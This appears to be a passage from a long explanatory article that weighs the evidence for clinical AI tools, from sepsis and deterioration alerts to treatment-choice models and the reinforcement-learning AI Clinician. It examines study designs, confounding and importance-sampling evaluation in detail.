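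| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 600 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Confirmed late or never | 400 | 70 | 17.5% |

Mortality is 24% lower in the prompt group, although the alert saved nobody.

Differences between the patients could produce the same pattern. Clinicians quickly confirm sepsis when the signs are obvious, and they would probably have treated those patients quickly without an alert. They take longer to confirm it when the signs are confusing, and those patients might have had poor outcomes with or without the software.

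Adams and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure and described the result as an association. But the records may not show how busy the team was at the time. Every patient in the comparison was at a hospital with TREWS running, so even a perfect adjustment would have estimated the effect of answering a TREWS alert quickly, not the effect of having TREWS.

There is better evidence that clinicians took the system seriously. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS issued 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, nearly three-quarters within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Similar rule-based alerts at other hospitals had been right less than 20% of the time.

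### COMPOSER before and after

COMPOSER is a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers) that predicts sepsis. The University of California San Diego introduced it in two emergency departments in late 2022. When a patient's score was high, nurses saw a warning in the electronic record and decided whether to call a physician. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after.

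Mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The published effect is 1.9 points because the researchers compared the 9.5% with a forecast of mortality without COMPOSER. They used a statistical model that accounted for season, existing trends and how ill the patients were, and forecast mortality of 11.4%, with a range of 9.8% to 13.0%. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on a predicted rise in mortality that did not occur. The forecast may well be right, since winter is a bad time in emergency departments.

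The number of patients with sepsis also rose, from about 7.2 a day before launch to 7.9 a day after. The study defined sepsis partly by cultures and antibiotics, and alerts prompt staff to order both. If the alerts added mild infections to the count, mortality would fall without any patient doing better. But severity scores at diagnosis were about the same in both periods, which is evidence against this, and a busy winter could explain the extra patients.

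Boussina and colleagues suggest faster antibiotics as the likely mechanism. Their regression predicts that an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness would wait 14.5 hours for antibiotics if the nurse answered the alert with "No infection suspected", and 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify a physician at once. But this comparison has the same problem as the TREWS study, because nurses give the second answer when a patient looks infected, and those patients get antibiotics sooner even without an alert.

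The study's stronger finding is that more patients than forecast received the full recommended package of sepsis tests and treatments (53.4% versus 48.4%). The researchers did not evaluate how the alerts affected patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

A trial in Thailand avoided some of these difficulties by randomizing clusters of patients in one emergency department to an alert or to usual care. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% in the other group. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. The review found a significant improvement in patient outcomes in only two of the three deployments it examined, TREWS and COMPOSER. Those two studies had weaker designs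 but reported lower mortality, while the randomized trial showed only faster treatment. The trial may have been too small to detect a change in deaths.

### Alerts for deterioration and death

The more convincing evidence comes from alerts that are not tied to one disease. In Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) randomized 15,965 hospital patients treated by 39 physicians. A neural network read every patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) and estimated the risk of death. In the intervention group, the patient's physician received the report, with a warning if the risk was high. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 3.6% of patients died within 90 days with the alerts and 4.3% without them, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients.

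Most of the reduction was among patients with high-risk ECGs, who died at 0.69 times the rate of similar patients in the control group. A real effect should appear there, because physicians received warnings only about these patients. The same physicians treated both groups, so if the warnings made them more watchful with all their patients, the trial would have understated the benefit.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that 0.2% of the high-risk patients died of cardiac causes with the alert and 2.4% without it. This result is harder to believe, because a twelvefold difference is out of proportion to the fall in deaths from all causes. It probably reflects small numbers of deaths.

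This trial is especially relevant to black-box models because fewer patients died in the alert group even though nobody could tell the physicians which feature of the tracing had led the network to predict a high risk of death. The prediction also didn't identify a disease or suggest a drug. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but the trial was not designed to show which part of that care helped, so another hospital can't be sure what it would need to copy.

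The largest recent trial tested CONCERN, a system that researchers at Columbia University helped to develop. It calculates a risk score every hour from how often and when nurses check on a patient. Nurses tend to watch a patient more closely when something seems wrong, often before the vital signs change. In the trial, published in 2025, researchers randomized 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or continue usual care. According to NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the CONCERN units and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 admissions. Patients in the CONCERN units also went home sooner.

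That is a relative reduction of about 42%. The raw percentages could exaggerate the effect, because the researchers randomized units, not individual patients. Randomizing 74 units is less likely to produce similar groups than randomizing 60,000 people, so the comparison units may, by chance, have had sicker patients. Previous warning systems, built on vital signs and laboratory tests, had given mixed results.

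The evidence for CHARTwatch, a system at a teaching hospital in Toronto, is weaker, although the intervention was unusually thorough. Every hour, CHARTwatch collects the laboratory results and vital signs of patients on the general medicine wards and sorts the patients into risk groups. *From compute to care* reports that high-risk alerts go straight to phones that the medical teams and charge nurses carry around the clock. The charge nurses also get an e-mail about all their patients twice a day.

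Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated CHARTwatch without randomization but with a comparison group. They studied 13,649 general-medicine admissions from before and after the launch, and 8,470 admissions to specialty wards that never had the alerts. Among patients not receiving palliative care, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.6% on the general wards and from 2.1% to 1.9% on the specialty wards. If the general wards would otherwise have followed the same trend as the specialty wards, CHARTwatch accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of the drop, which could easily be chance with groups of this size.

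The timing adds to the doubt because the comparison spans the arrival of COVID-19. The system's first period of use ran from late 2020 to mid-2022, according to *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*. The study included the specialty wards because they went through the pandemic too, but the pandemic may have changed their mix of patients differently.

### Why some alerts helped

Each of these studies tested a model, message and staff together, so none can show which one made the difference. Comparing the studies still rules out some explanations. Accuracy alone is not enough, since the new Epic model ranks patients' risk well but nobody yet knows whether it saves lives.

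An alert has to give its recipient new information. The original Epic model failed to do this because it relied on what physicians had already ordered. CONCERN also deliberately draws on clinicians' suspicions, but it alerts physicians to a nurse's worry that they may not yet share.

Earlier alerts are not always better, though. Clinicians asked the TREWS developers to hold back alerts until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction, which gave staff less lead time but made them more willing to believe the alerts.

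If a nurse needs five minutes to check a patient, Michigan's rate of 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours means almost three hours of nursing time per case, including the cases that a physician would have caught anyway. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. COMPOSER instead returns "indeterminate" and sends no alert if a patient's data look too unlike the training records, which in earlier tests removed 75% of false alarms. Nurses in San Diego saw an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and dismissed only about 6% without an answer. However, patients with unusual illnesses get no warning, and they may be the ones a tired clinician is most likely to miss.

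Alerts work better when they lead to a definite next step. Another Taiwanese trial, with 43,234 patients, used ECG alerts to find heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which are treated by opening the artery as fast as possible. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to that procedure fell from 96 minutes to 82. CHARTwatch also had a set response for high-risk patients. But the mortality alert in Lin's trial worked even though it left the physician to decide what was wrong, so a fixed protocol isn't always essential.

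Someone also has to be free to respond to an alert. San Diego sent its alerts to nurses because an emergency physician may be looking after 15 to 20 patients and may not have the right chart open. In the system described in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), nurses at a remote site review each alert before they contact the hospital's rapid-response team, which spares ward staff the false alerts.

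The same model can have different results at different hospitals. The two San Diego departments ran COMPOSER with the same alert over the same months, and both gave more patients the full sepsis package. Mortality fell significantly at the safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients, but not at the specialist referral centre. Perhaps the referral centre was already identifying most of the patients whom early treatment could save, or perhaps five months was too short to detect a benefit there.

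## Choosing between established treatments

The alerts in those trials flagged patients at high risk and left treatment decisions to the staff. A model that ranks drug A above drug B for the woman with heart failure takes over part of the physician's decision. Its ranking is also much harder to check, because she will take only one of the two drugs.

Such a model estimates the individual treatment effect, which is a patient's expected outcome with one treatment minus the expected outcome with the other:

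effect(*x*) = E[outcome | *x*, drug A] − E[outcome | *x*, drug B]

Here *x* is all the model's input about the patient, and E is an average over patients with those characteristics. If 18% of women like her would be admitted to hospital on drug A and 22% on drug B, the effect is −4 percentage points, which favours drug A because admission is a bad outcome. Although the effect is called "individual", it is an average, so the model would give two women with identical records the same estimate even if they responded to the drugs in opposite ways.

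### Estimating the effect from a trial

A randomized trial of drug A against drug B provides two groups of patients who, apart from their treatment, differ only by chance. The simplest method is to train one ordinary risk model on the patients who took drug A and another on those who took drug B. For a new patient, researchers run both models and subtract one predicted risk from the other.

Subtracting one model's prediction from the other's combines their errors. If each model is typically off by 3 percentage points, and the errors are unrelated, the difference is typically off by about 4 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), which is as large as the woman's estimated effect. Training also pushes each model to capture factors that raise the risk under both drugs, such as age, although much of their effect cancels out in the subtraction.

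Researchers can instead train a single model to predict the difference in a patient's risk between the two drugs. They can't observe this difference, because each patient takes only one drug, so they construct a stand-in. In a trial that assigns half the patients to each drug, a patient who did not have the event gets the value 0, one who had it on drug A gets +2, and one who had it on drug B gets −2. Suppose 1,000 similar patients join the trial, and 60 of the 500 on drug A have the event, against 35 of the 500 on drug B. The values add up to 120 − 70 = 50, an average of 0.05 per patient, which equals the difference between the event rates of 12% and 7%. A model trained to predict the stand-in therefore learns the treatment effect directly. But a single patient's value is a very poor measure of the effect on that patient, so the method needs data from many patients.

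### Estimating it from records

Hospital records cover far more patients than trials do, but using them brings back confounding. In the earlier heart-failure example, a model could have corrected for the confounding only if the records had included severity. Researchers must therefore assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of drug and the outcome.

Researchers must also assume that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each drug. The pneumonia records would not meet this condition if all asthma patients had gone to intensive care. Finally, "drug A" must mean the same treatment in every record. If one hospital starts patients on a low dose and another on the full dose, the estimated effect is for a mixture of the two, which no physician would prescribe.

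Researchers can check whether both drugs were used for a given kind of patient by counting how many such patients received each one. They have no similar check for factors missing from the data, so the best-known models for choosing a treatment rely on trials.

### Copying specialists instead

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments to hospitals. Engineers at IBM and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it on the treatments that specialists would choose, instead of estimating treatment effects by the method above.

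In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides about the program. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and largely attributed them to training on a small number of "synthetic", or invented, cases. Best Practice AI, which catalogues uses of artificial intelligence, adds that only one or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. Healthcare Dive reports that the slides dated from June and July 2017 and quoted a Florida physician who told IBM that his hospital could not use the product for most cases.

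IBM told Fortune (2018) that the account was neither accurate nor timely, and that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that the unsafe recommendations came from IBM's tests of the system and had never reached a real patient, according to Advisory Board (2018). STAT found no reports of deaths. The slides are therefore good evidence that the product was badly trained, but they offer little evidence about whether it harmed patients.

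Training Watson on more cases from more doctors would have made it better at reproducing specialist opinion. Gizmodo Australia points out that hospitals elsewhere may have been receiving the preferences of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors when they expected an analysis of patient data. Reproducing specialist opinion could be useful in a hospital with no specialist. But if the specialists favour a less effective drug, a program trained on their choices will recommend it too, and will still score well on a test of how often it agrees with specialists.

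### Prognostic and predictive models

Cancer researchers distinguish two kinds of model that look like risk scores. A prognostic model estimates how the disease will progress whatever the treatment. A predictive model, in their narrower sense of the word, estimates how much a particular treatment will help.

A prognostic model can be enough to guide treatment. In Urology Times, the radiation oncologist Amar Kishan compares two men with prostate cancer for whom hormone therapy halves the risk that the cancer will spread. One man's risk falls from 20% to 10% and the other's from 2% to 1%, so the first man's absolute benefit is ten times as large. A prognostic model can show this difference by estimating each man's risk without treatment. The treatment threshold relies on the same reasoning, with benefit calculated as the untreated risk multiplied by a fixed relative reduction.

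A predictive model is needed when the relative reduction itself differs between patients. The table shows Kishan's two patients and two invented ones whose relative reductions differ. The last column gives the number needed to treat, which is 100 divided by the absolute benefit in percentage points.

| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Relative reduction | Absolute benefit | Patients treated per event avoided |
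|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kishan, higher risk | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 points | 10 |
| Kishan, lower risk | 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 point | 100 |
| Invented, responsive tumour | 12% | 7% | 42% | 5 points | 20 |
| Invented, unresponsive tumour | 4% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 0.5 points | 200 |

If hormone therapy has the same side effects for everyone, many physicians would recommend it when treating 20 patients prevents one event, but hesitate when it takes 200.

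To show that a model is predictive, researchers test for an interaction, meaning a difference in the treatment's effect between the patients whom the model calls positive and those it calls negative. They often express each effect as a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which treated and untreated patients have the event. A ratio of 1 means no effect. With *b*₁ and *b*₂ as the logarithms of the two hazard ratios, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ as their standard errors, the test statistic is

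*z* = (*b*₁ − *b*₂) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²).

If the treatment works equally well in both groups, chance alone takes *z* beyond about 2 in either direction only one time in twenty.

A treatment's effect can be the same in two groups but statistically significant in only one, because the other group is smaller or had fewer events. Comparing significance between the groups therefore can't replace the interaction test. Interactions are also hard to detect, because the difference in effect between two equal halves of a trial has twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many patients as detecting the average effect, and most trials enrol only enough patients for the latter.

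### A biopsy model for prostate cancer

Men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer that has not spread often also receive androgen deprivation therapy, a hormone treatment that suppresses testosterone. It reduces the chance of spread but can cause hot flushes, loss of libido, loss of muscle and thinner bones. Most men treated with radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body), so many have the hormone treatment without benefiting from it.

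Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, built a model to identify the men who benefit from hormone therapy. They cut scanned biopsy slides from four trials into more than 2.5 million small patches and trained a neural network to recognize tissue features without outcome data. A second network combined those features with clinical data from 2,024 men and produced a score, called delta, that estimates how much hormone therapy would reduce a man's risk of metastasis. The researchers classed the top third of scores as positive, partly because that cut-off gave the largest difference in treatment effect among the men set aside for tuning.

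In the training data, all the men who received hormone therapy came from one trial, RTOG 9910, and all those who did not came from another, RTOG 0126. Neither trial randomized men to receive hormones or not, so the network could have learned some other difference between the trials instead of the drugs' effect. That error would make the model less accurate, but it could not produce a false success in the final test, which used a trial that had randomized men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormones.

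That trial, RTOG 9408, supplied 1,594 men with a median follow-up of 14.9 years. The researchers fixed the model before testing it and passed it to two statisticians whom they describe as independent, although the paper lists both under Artera, the company that sells the test. The estimated share of men with distant metastases after 15 years was:

| | Radiotherapy alone | With hormones | Absolute benefit (95% range) | Hazard ratio (95% range) |
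|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (543 men) | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 points (5.4 to 15.5) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) |
| Negative (1,051 men) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 points (−2.8 to 3.7) | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |

About 10 men who test positive would have to take hormone therapy to prevent one metastasis, compared with about 200 men who test negative. The logarithms of the hazard ratios are −1.08 and −0.08, and the confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.31 and 0.23. Dividing the difference of 1.00 by its standard error of 0.38 gives a *z* of about 2.6. If the treatment effect were the same in both groups, chance would produce a difference that large in about one in a hundred trials. Spratt and colleagues reported the same figure, an interaction P value of 0.01, in the abstract of their preprint. The abstract of the journal version omits it and describes each group's result separately.

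The interaction is therefore real but imprecise evidence that the effect differs between the groups. The ratio of the two hazard ratios is 0.37, with a range from roughly 0.18 to 0.78, so the difference could be large or fairly small. The word "negative" is also stronger than the data justify. A benefit of 3.7 percentage points, the top of the range for negative men, would mean treating 27 men to prevent one metastasis, and some men would accept hormones for that chance of benefit.

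The model made less difference to other outcomes. Deaths from prostate cancer followed the same pattern as metastases, but the study counted only deaths in men who already had metastases, so they don't separately confirm the result. The interaction P value was 0.23 for overall survival and 0.31 for metastasis-free survival. Spratt and colleagues reply that 78% of the deaths in the trial had other causes, which would obscure a difference in cancer outcomes. That explanation is reasonable, but it also gives an older man with heart disease reason to care less about the result.

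Physicians cannot easily check the model against what they know. Tissue features, including the pathologist's grade of the tumour, account for more than 86% of its output. Yet the men it classified as positive and those it classified as negative had similar risk groups and similar blood levels of PSA, the protein doctors use to monitor prostate cancer.

### How far regulators and guidelines have gone

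In July 2025 the FDA authorized software called ArteraAI Prostate to estimate a man's ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. The authorization does not cover predicting who will benefit from hormone therapy. Artera sells a similarly named product, the ArteraAI Prostate Test, and promotes it for that purpose.

The guidelines are harder to interpret. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, added the test to its prostate guidelines in 2024. Urology Times (2024) reported that the guidelines recommended short-term hormones with radiotherapy for intermediate-risk men with a positive result. According to Targeted Oncology, the panel rated the evidence as level 1B, which means it comes from randomized trials with narrow ranges of uncertainty. An undated Artera brochure calls the test the only predictive tool for short-term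 hormone therapy that the NCCN recommends. But the company's website, citing the first version of the 2027 guidelines, says the test is included "as a prognostic test". The panel may have changed its position, or the company may have worded its claim more carefully.

The guideline and the study are not fully independent of each other either. Spratt is the first author of *NCCN Guidelines® Insights*, a 2026 summary of the panel's discussions, although the summary deals with other topics.

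Specialists disagree about how much the RTOG 9408 result can support. Jason Efstathiou, a radiation oncologist at Harvard, told a 2026 conference that the model was both prognostic and predictive. But UroToday's *Can Genomics/Artificial Intelligence Help to Minimize Over- or Undertreatment?* (2026) also records his warning that analyses done after a trial ends only generate hypotheses until someone tests them prospectively. The review *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* (2026) calls such models promising but not fully ready for use, for much the same reason. However, the randomization in RTOG 9408 is just as valid for an analysis done decades later, provided the researchers had not already tried other models on the same men.

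The researchers had tried at least one earlier version of the algorithm. A conference abstract on UROONCO, a European urology site, describes a version trained on 3,935 men and tested on 1,719 from RTOG 9408, with an interaction P value of 0.0021. The later version had a weaker result, so they did not simply publish whichever scored best, but RTOG 9408 was no longer an entirely new test.

The evidence is stronger for a different test, a gene test that the prospective BALANCE trial was designed to validate. The trial randomized men whose cancer had returned after surgery to radiotherapy with or without apalutamide, a hormone drug. ASTRO's *First-of-its-kind genomic test predicts benefit from hormone therapy added to radiation* (2025) reports that men with one genetic subtype of tumour had much lower risks of recurrence and metastasis with the drug, while the others saw no improvement.

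Physicians are already acting on the biopsy model. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Australia the model changed 55 of 200 decisions about hormone therapy, mostly from giving it to withholding it. These interim results don't include how the men fared. If the model is wrong about some of them, any resulting metastases may take ten years to appear.

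### Oxygen targets in intensive care

A patient on a ventilator needs enough oxygen to keep the organs alive, but too much can damage them. Staff adjust the supply to reach a target saturation, the percentage of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use. Trials comparing lower and higher targets found no overall difference in deaths.

A treatment can have large effects on some patients even when its average effect is zero. If a lower oxygen target saved 6 in every 100 patients of one kind and killed 6 in every 100 of another, a trial with equal numbers of each would show no overall difference in deaths. To look for such differences between patients, Buell, Spicer and colleagues trained a model on 1,682 patients from an American trial and tested it on 965 from a trial in Australia and New Zealand (*Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill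 Adults*, 2024). Both trials had randomized patients to a lower or a higher target, so the model's training data allowed a fairer comparison than the prostate model's.

Patients did better when their target matched the model's recommendation (interaction P = 0.02). Because the trial had assigned targets at random, about half of the test patients had received the target the model recommended, which let the researchers estimate the effect of following it. They estimated that doing so, by adjusting a setting every ventilator already has, would have reduced deaths within 28 days by 6.4 percentage points (range 1.9 to 10.9), or about one death for every 16 patients.

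In an accompanying editorial, the critical-care specialist Derek Angus called the consequences "staggering" if the results were true and generalizable, as quoted in UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators*. The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. The model's estimates for individual patients ranged from a 27-percentage-point decrease in the risk of death with a lower oxygen target to a 34-point increase. Few intensive care treatments have effects that large, and a model trained on fewer than 2,000 people will produce some extreme estimates by chance. JournalFeed's *What If We Used Personalized Oxygen Saturation Targets?*, a summary for clinicians, treats the analysis as a source of hypotheses.

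UK-ROX, a British trial that has since reported, randomized 16,500 ventilated adults in 97 intensive care units to a target of 88% to 92% or to usual care with no upper limit, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and Shahid, 2025) found no reduction in deaths at 90 days. This neither confirms nor refutes Buell and colleagues, since opposite effects in different patients would also average out to no effect. UK-ROX has about 17 times as many patients as the trial on which they tested their model, so running the model on its data would be a much harder test. Its comparison with usual care is not quite the same as the earlier trial's, however. Martin told CHEST Physician that tailoring oxygen to the individual patient remains an open problem.

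### Randomizing patients to the model's advice

The prostate and oxygen results both come from trials that finished before anyone used the model. Researchers also build a model's output into new trials, in more than one way.

UroToday describes two American trials of Decipher, a score based on the activity of 22 genes in the tumour. Both test whether lighter treatment is safe for men with low scores and whether heavier treatment is worthwhile for men with high scores. PREDICT-RT, for high-risk cancer, finished enrolling in August 2025, and GUIDANCE is studying men at intermediate risk. This design tests the change in treatment that a physician would make after seeing the score. It also matters for the biopsy model, because Decipher and the Artera test agree only moderately, and a man with a low score on one and a high score on the other has no obvious way to decide which to follow.

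The other design randomizes patients to care with or without a model and compares their outcomes. PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool for choosing an antidepressant, has been tested in such a trial. Many people stop their first antidepressant early because of side effects or because it does not work, and physicians have little information to guide their choice. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, the developers built the prediction model from randomized trials and British patient registries. Patients rate how much they would mind common side effects. The tool then shows a short list of drugs, with the side effects and predicted benefit of each, and the patient chooses one with the physician's help.

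Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues randomized 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom to the PETRUSHKA tool or to usual care, and published the results in March 2026 in *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*. After eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% of the usual-care group, so about ten people had to use the tool for one more to stay on treatment. Fewer people in the PETRUSHKA group stopped because of side effects (9% compared with 16%).

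At 24 weeks the PETRUSHKA group also had milder depression, by an adjusted 1.9 points on a 27-point questionnaire. This finding is weaker, because the scores came from 129 people in each group, fewer than half of those who had entered the trial. If the people who dropped out of one group were doing worse than those who dropped out of the other, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, despite randomization. Patients also knew whether they had used the tool, and people who help choose a drug may stay on it longer and rate their mood more favorably. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

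The University of Oxford (2026), which developed PETRUSHKA, called the trial the first proof that a clinical prediction tool works in mental health. The trial supports using PETRUSHKA as a whole, but it cannot show how much the predictions contributed, because the patients who received them also reviewed a list of side effects and said which they most wanted to avoid. A physician could ask about that without a model. A trial with a third group, whose members rated the side effects and then chose from an ordinary list of antidepressants, would separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of asking about side effects.

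Cipriani himself warned in an interview with ConsultantLive that the results may not carry over to patients unlike those whose data went into the model, such as patients in psychiatric clinics, many of whom have already tried several of the drugs on the list. The results hinted at a larger benefit in primary care.

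## Choosing doses step by step from hospital records

The prostate and oxygen models each make one recommendation per patient. A patient in septic shock needs a new decision every few hours, and each dose changes the condition the physician must treat next. For problems like this, researchers use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that looks for the sequence of decisions with the best eventual result.

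Septic shock is sepsis in which intravenous fluids alone cannot maintain the patient's blood pressure. The article *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Physicians traditionally give at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, then vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels, to raise mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. Too little treatment leaves organs short of blood, but excess fluid collects in the tissues and can also damage organs. Specialists still disagree about the right balance of fluid and vasopressor, and about whether one pressure target suits everyone.

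### State, action, reward and policy

A hypothetical man is in septic shock at eight in the morning. His state is a summary of his condition at that moment, including his blood pressure, blood tests and urine output. The action is the combination of fluid and vasopressor he receives over the next four hours. At noon he is in a new state, and the physician chooses again. The reward is a number assigned to the outcome, for example +100 if he is alive after 90 days and −100 if he is not.

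A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value is the average total reward patients would receive under it. If the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, and 80% of patients would survive, the value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60.

The algorithm finds the best policy by working backwards from the outcomes. Suppose that, in the records, 70% of patients in the man's state improved on a high vasopressor dose and 30% got worse, while on a low dose half improved and half got worse. If the improved state has a value of 60 and the worse state a value of −40, the high dose has a value of 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30, and the low dose has a value of 10. The algorithm therefore picks the high dose and gives the man's current state a value of 30. It can then use that value to evaluate the decisions that lead patients into his state.

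An algorithm may not experiment on patients the way a program learning a board game tries out moves, so it learns from the care that physicians have already given. This makes confounding a problem again, and Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that correcting for it is much harder when decisions come in sequence. The records must cover the physicians' reasons for every dose, not just for one choice of drug.

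### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London and elsewhere presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units.

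The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables. A clustering program sorted similar steps into 750 groups, called states. Each action combined one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The team then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated the best action for each state.

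The resulting policy is a table of 750 patient states, with one recommended pair of doses for each. The doses are easy to look up, but it is hard to say why the table recommends them, because each state combines dozens of measurements and its value depends on many other states. The team used a second model to show which measurements mattered most to the recommendations overall. In a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that this does not explain the advice for an individual patient.

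On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians had given. Patients in the test units received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%.

The 2018 paper made two claims for these doses. The first was that the policy had an estimated value of 84.5 in the test units, against 56.9 for the physicians. If the value depended only on survival, those figures would mean that about 8% of patients would die under the policy and 22% under the physicians. The conversion is rough, because the model slightly discounts later outcomes, and actual hospital mortality was 16.4%. But an improvement near that size would be extraordinary for a disease in which, according to the paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed to reduce deaths.

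The second claim was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations, and rose the further the doses were above or below them.

### Why patients with matching doses did better

The second claim doesn't show that the doses work, because a useless policy can produce the same pattern. Suppose a policy recommends no vasopressor for anyone. Physicians also give none to their mildest patients, of whom 10% die, and give the highest doses to their sickest, of whom 40% die. Mortality is then lowest where care matched the policy, even though following it would kill many of the sickest patients.

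Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues showed this with real patients in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They trained a policy much like the AI Clinician on 19,275 patients from the same Boston database and plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses. They made the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the doses matched, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

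Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-authored that study, which came out several months before their own paper. The second claim therefore adds almost nothing to the case for the AI Clinician, which depends on the first claim.

### How few patients test the policy

To estimate the value of a policy that no physician has followed, researchers look for patients who happened to receive the care that it would have recommended. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight. At each step, it divides the probability that the policy would take the recorded action by the probability that physicians would take it, and then multiplies the results:

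weight = (policy's probability ÷ physicians' probability) at step 1 × the same ratio at step 2 × … × the same ratio at the last step.

If the policy always recommends one action, it gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0, so a record gets a weight of zero if the physician departed from the policy at even one step. Suppose physicians take the recommended action with probability 0.1 at each of five steps. A record then has a 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, chance of matching the policy throughout, and a matching record gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1⁵, or 100,000. With 100,000 such records, the estimate would rest on about one patient, and if that patient lived, the policy's estimated survival rate would be 100%.

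Longer stays make matches rarer still, even when physicians usually agree with the policy:

| Chance that physicians take the recommended action at each step | Records that match for 5 steps | Records that match for 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 8,192 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 18 |

The average stay in the data that Gottesman and colleagues used lasted 13 steps. Of their 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the care that the learned policy recommended. Even a policy that always chose the physicians' most common action matched the care of only 167 patients.

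The 25 matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps, so the evaluation mostly left out the long, complicated illnesses for which a physician would most want advice.

To avoid giving any record zero weight, the AI Clinician's developers evaluated the policy as if it took its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. If that 1% is spread evenly, each of the other actions has a probability of about 0.0004. One disagreement with the recorded action then makes a record's weight roughly 2,400 times smaller than if the policy had recommended that action, so most records still count for very little.

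The developers also divided by the total weight, which keeps the estimate between −100 and +100. Without that correction, estimates in the 2018 evaluation study were wrong by many orders of magnitude. Dividing by the total makes the estimate look reasonable but doesn't make up for the missing patients.

### Objections and replies

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the original paper's 500 versions of the model, a policy of giving no fluid or vasopressor to anyone scored higher than the physicians.

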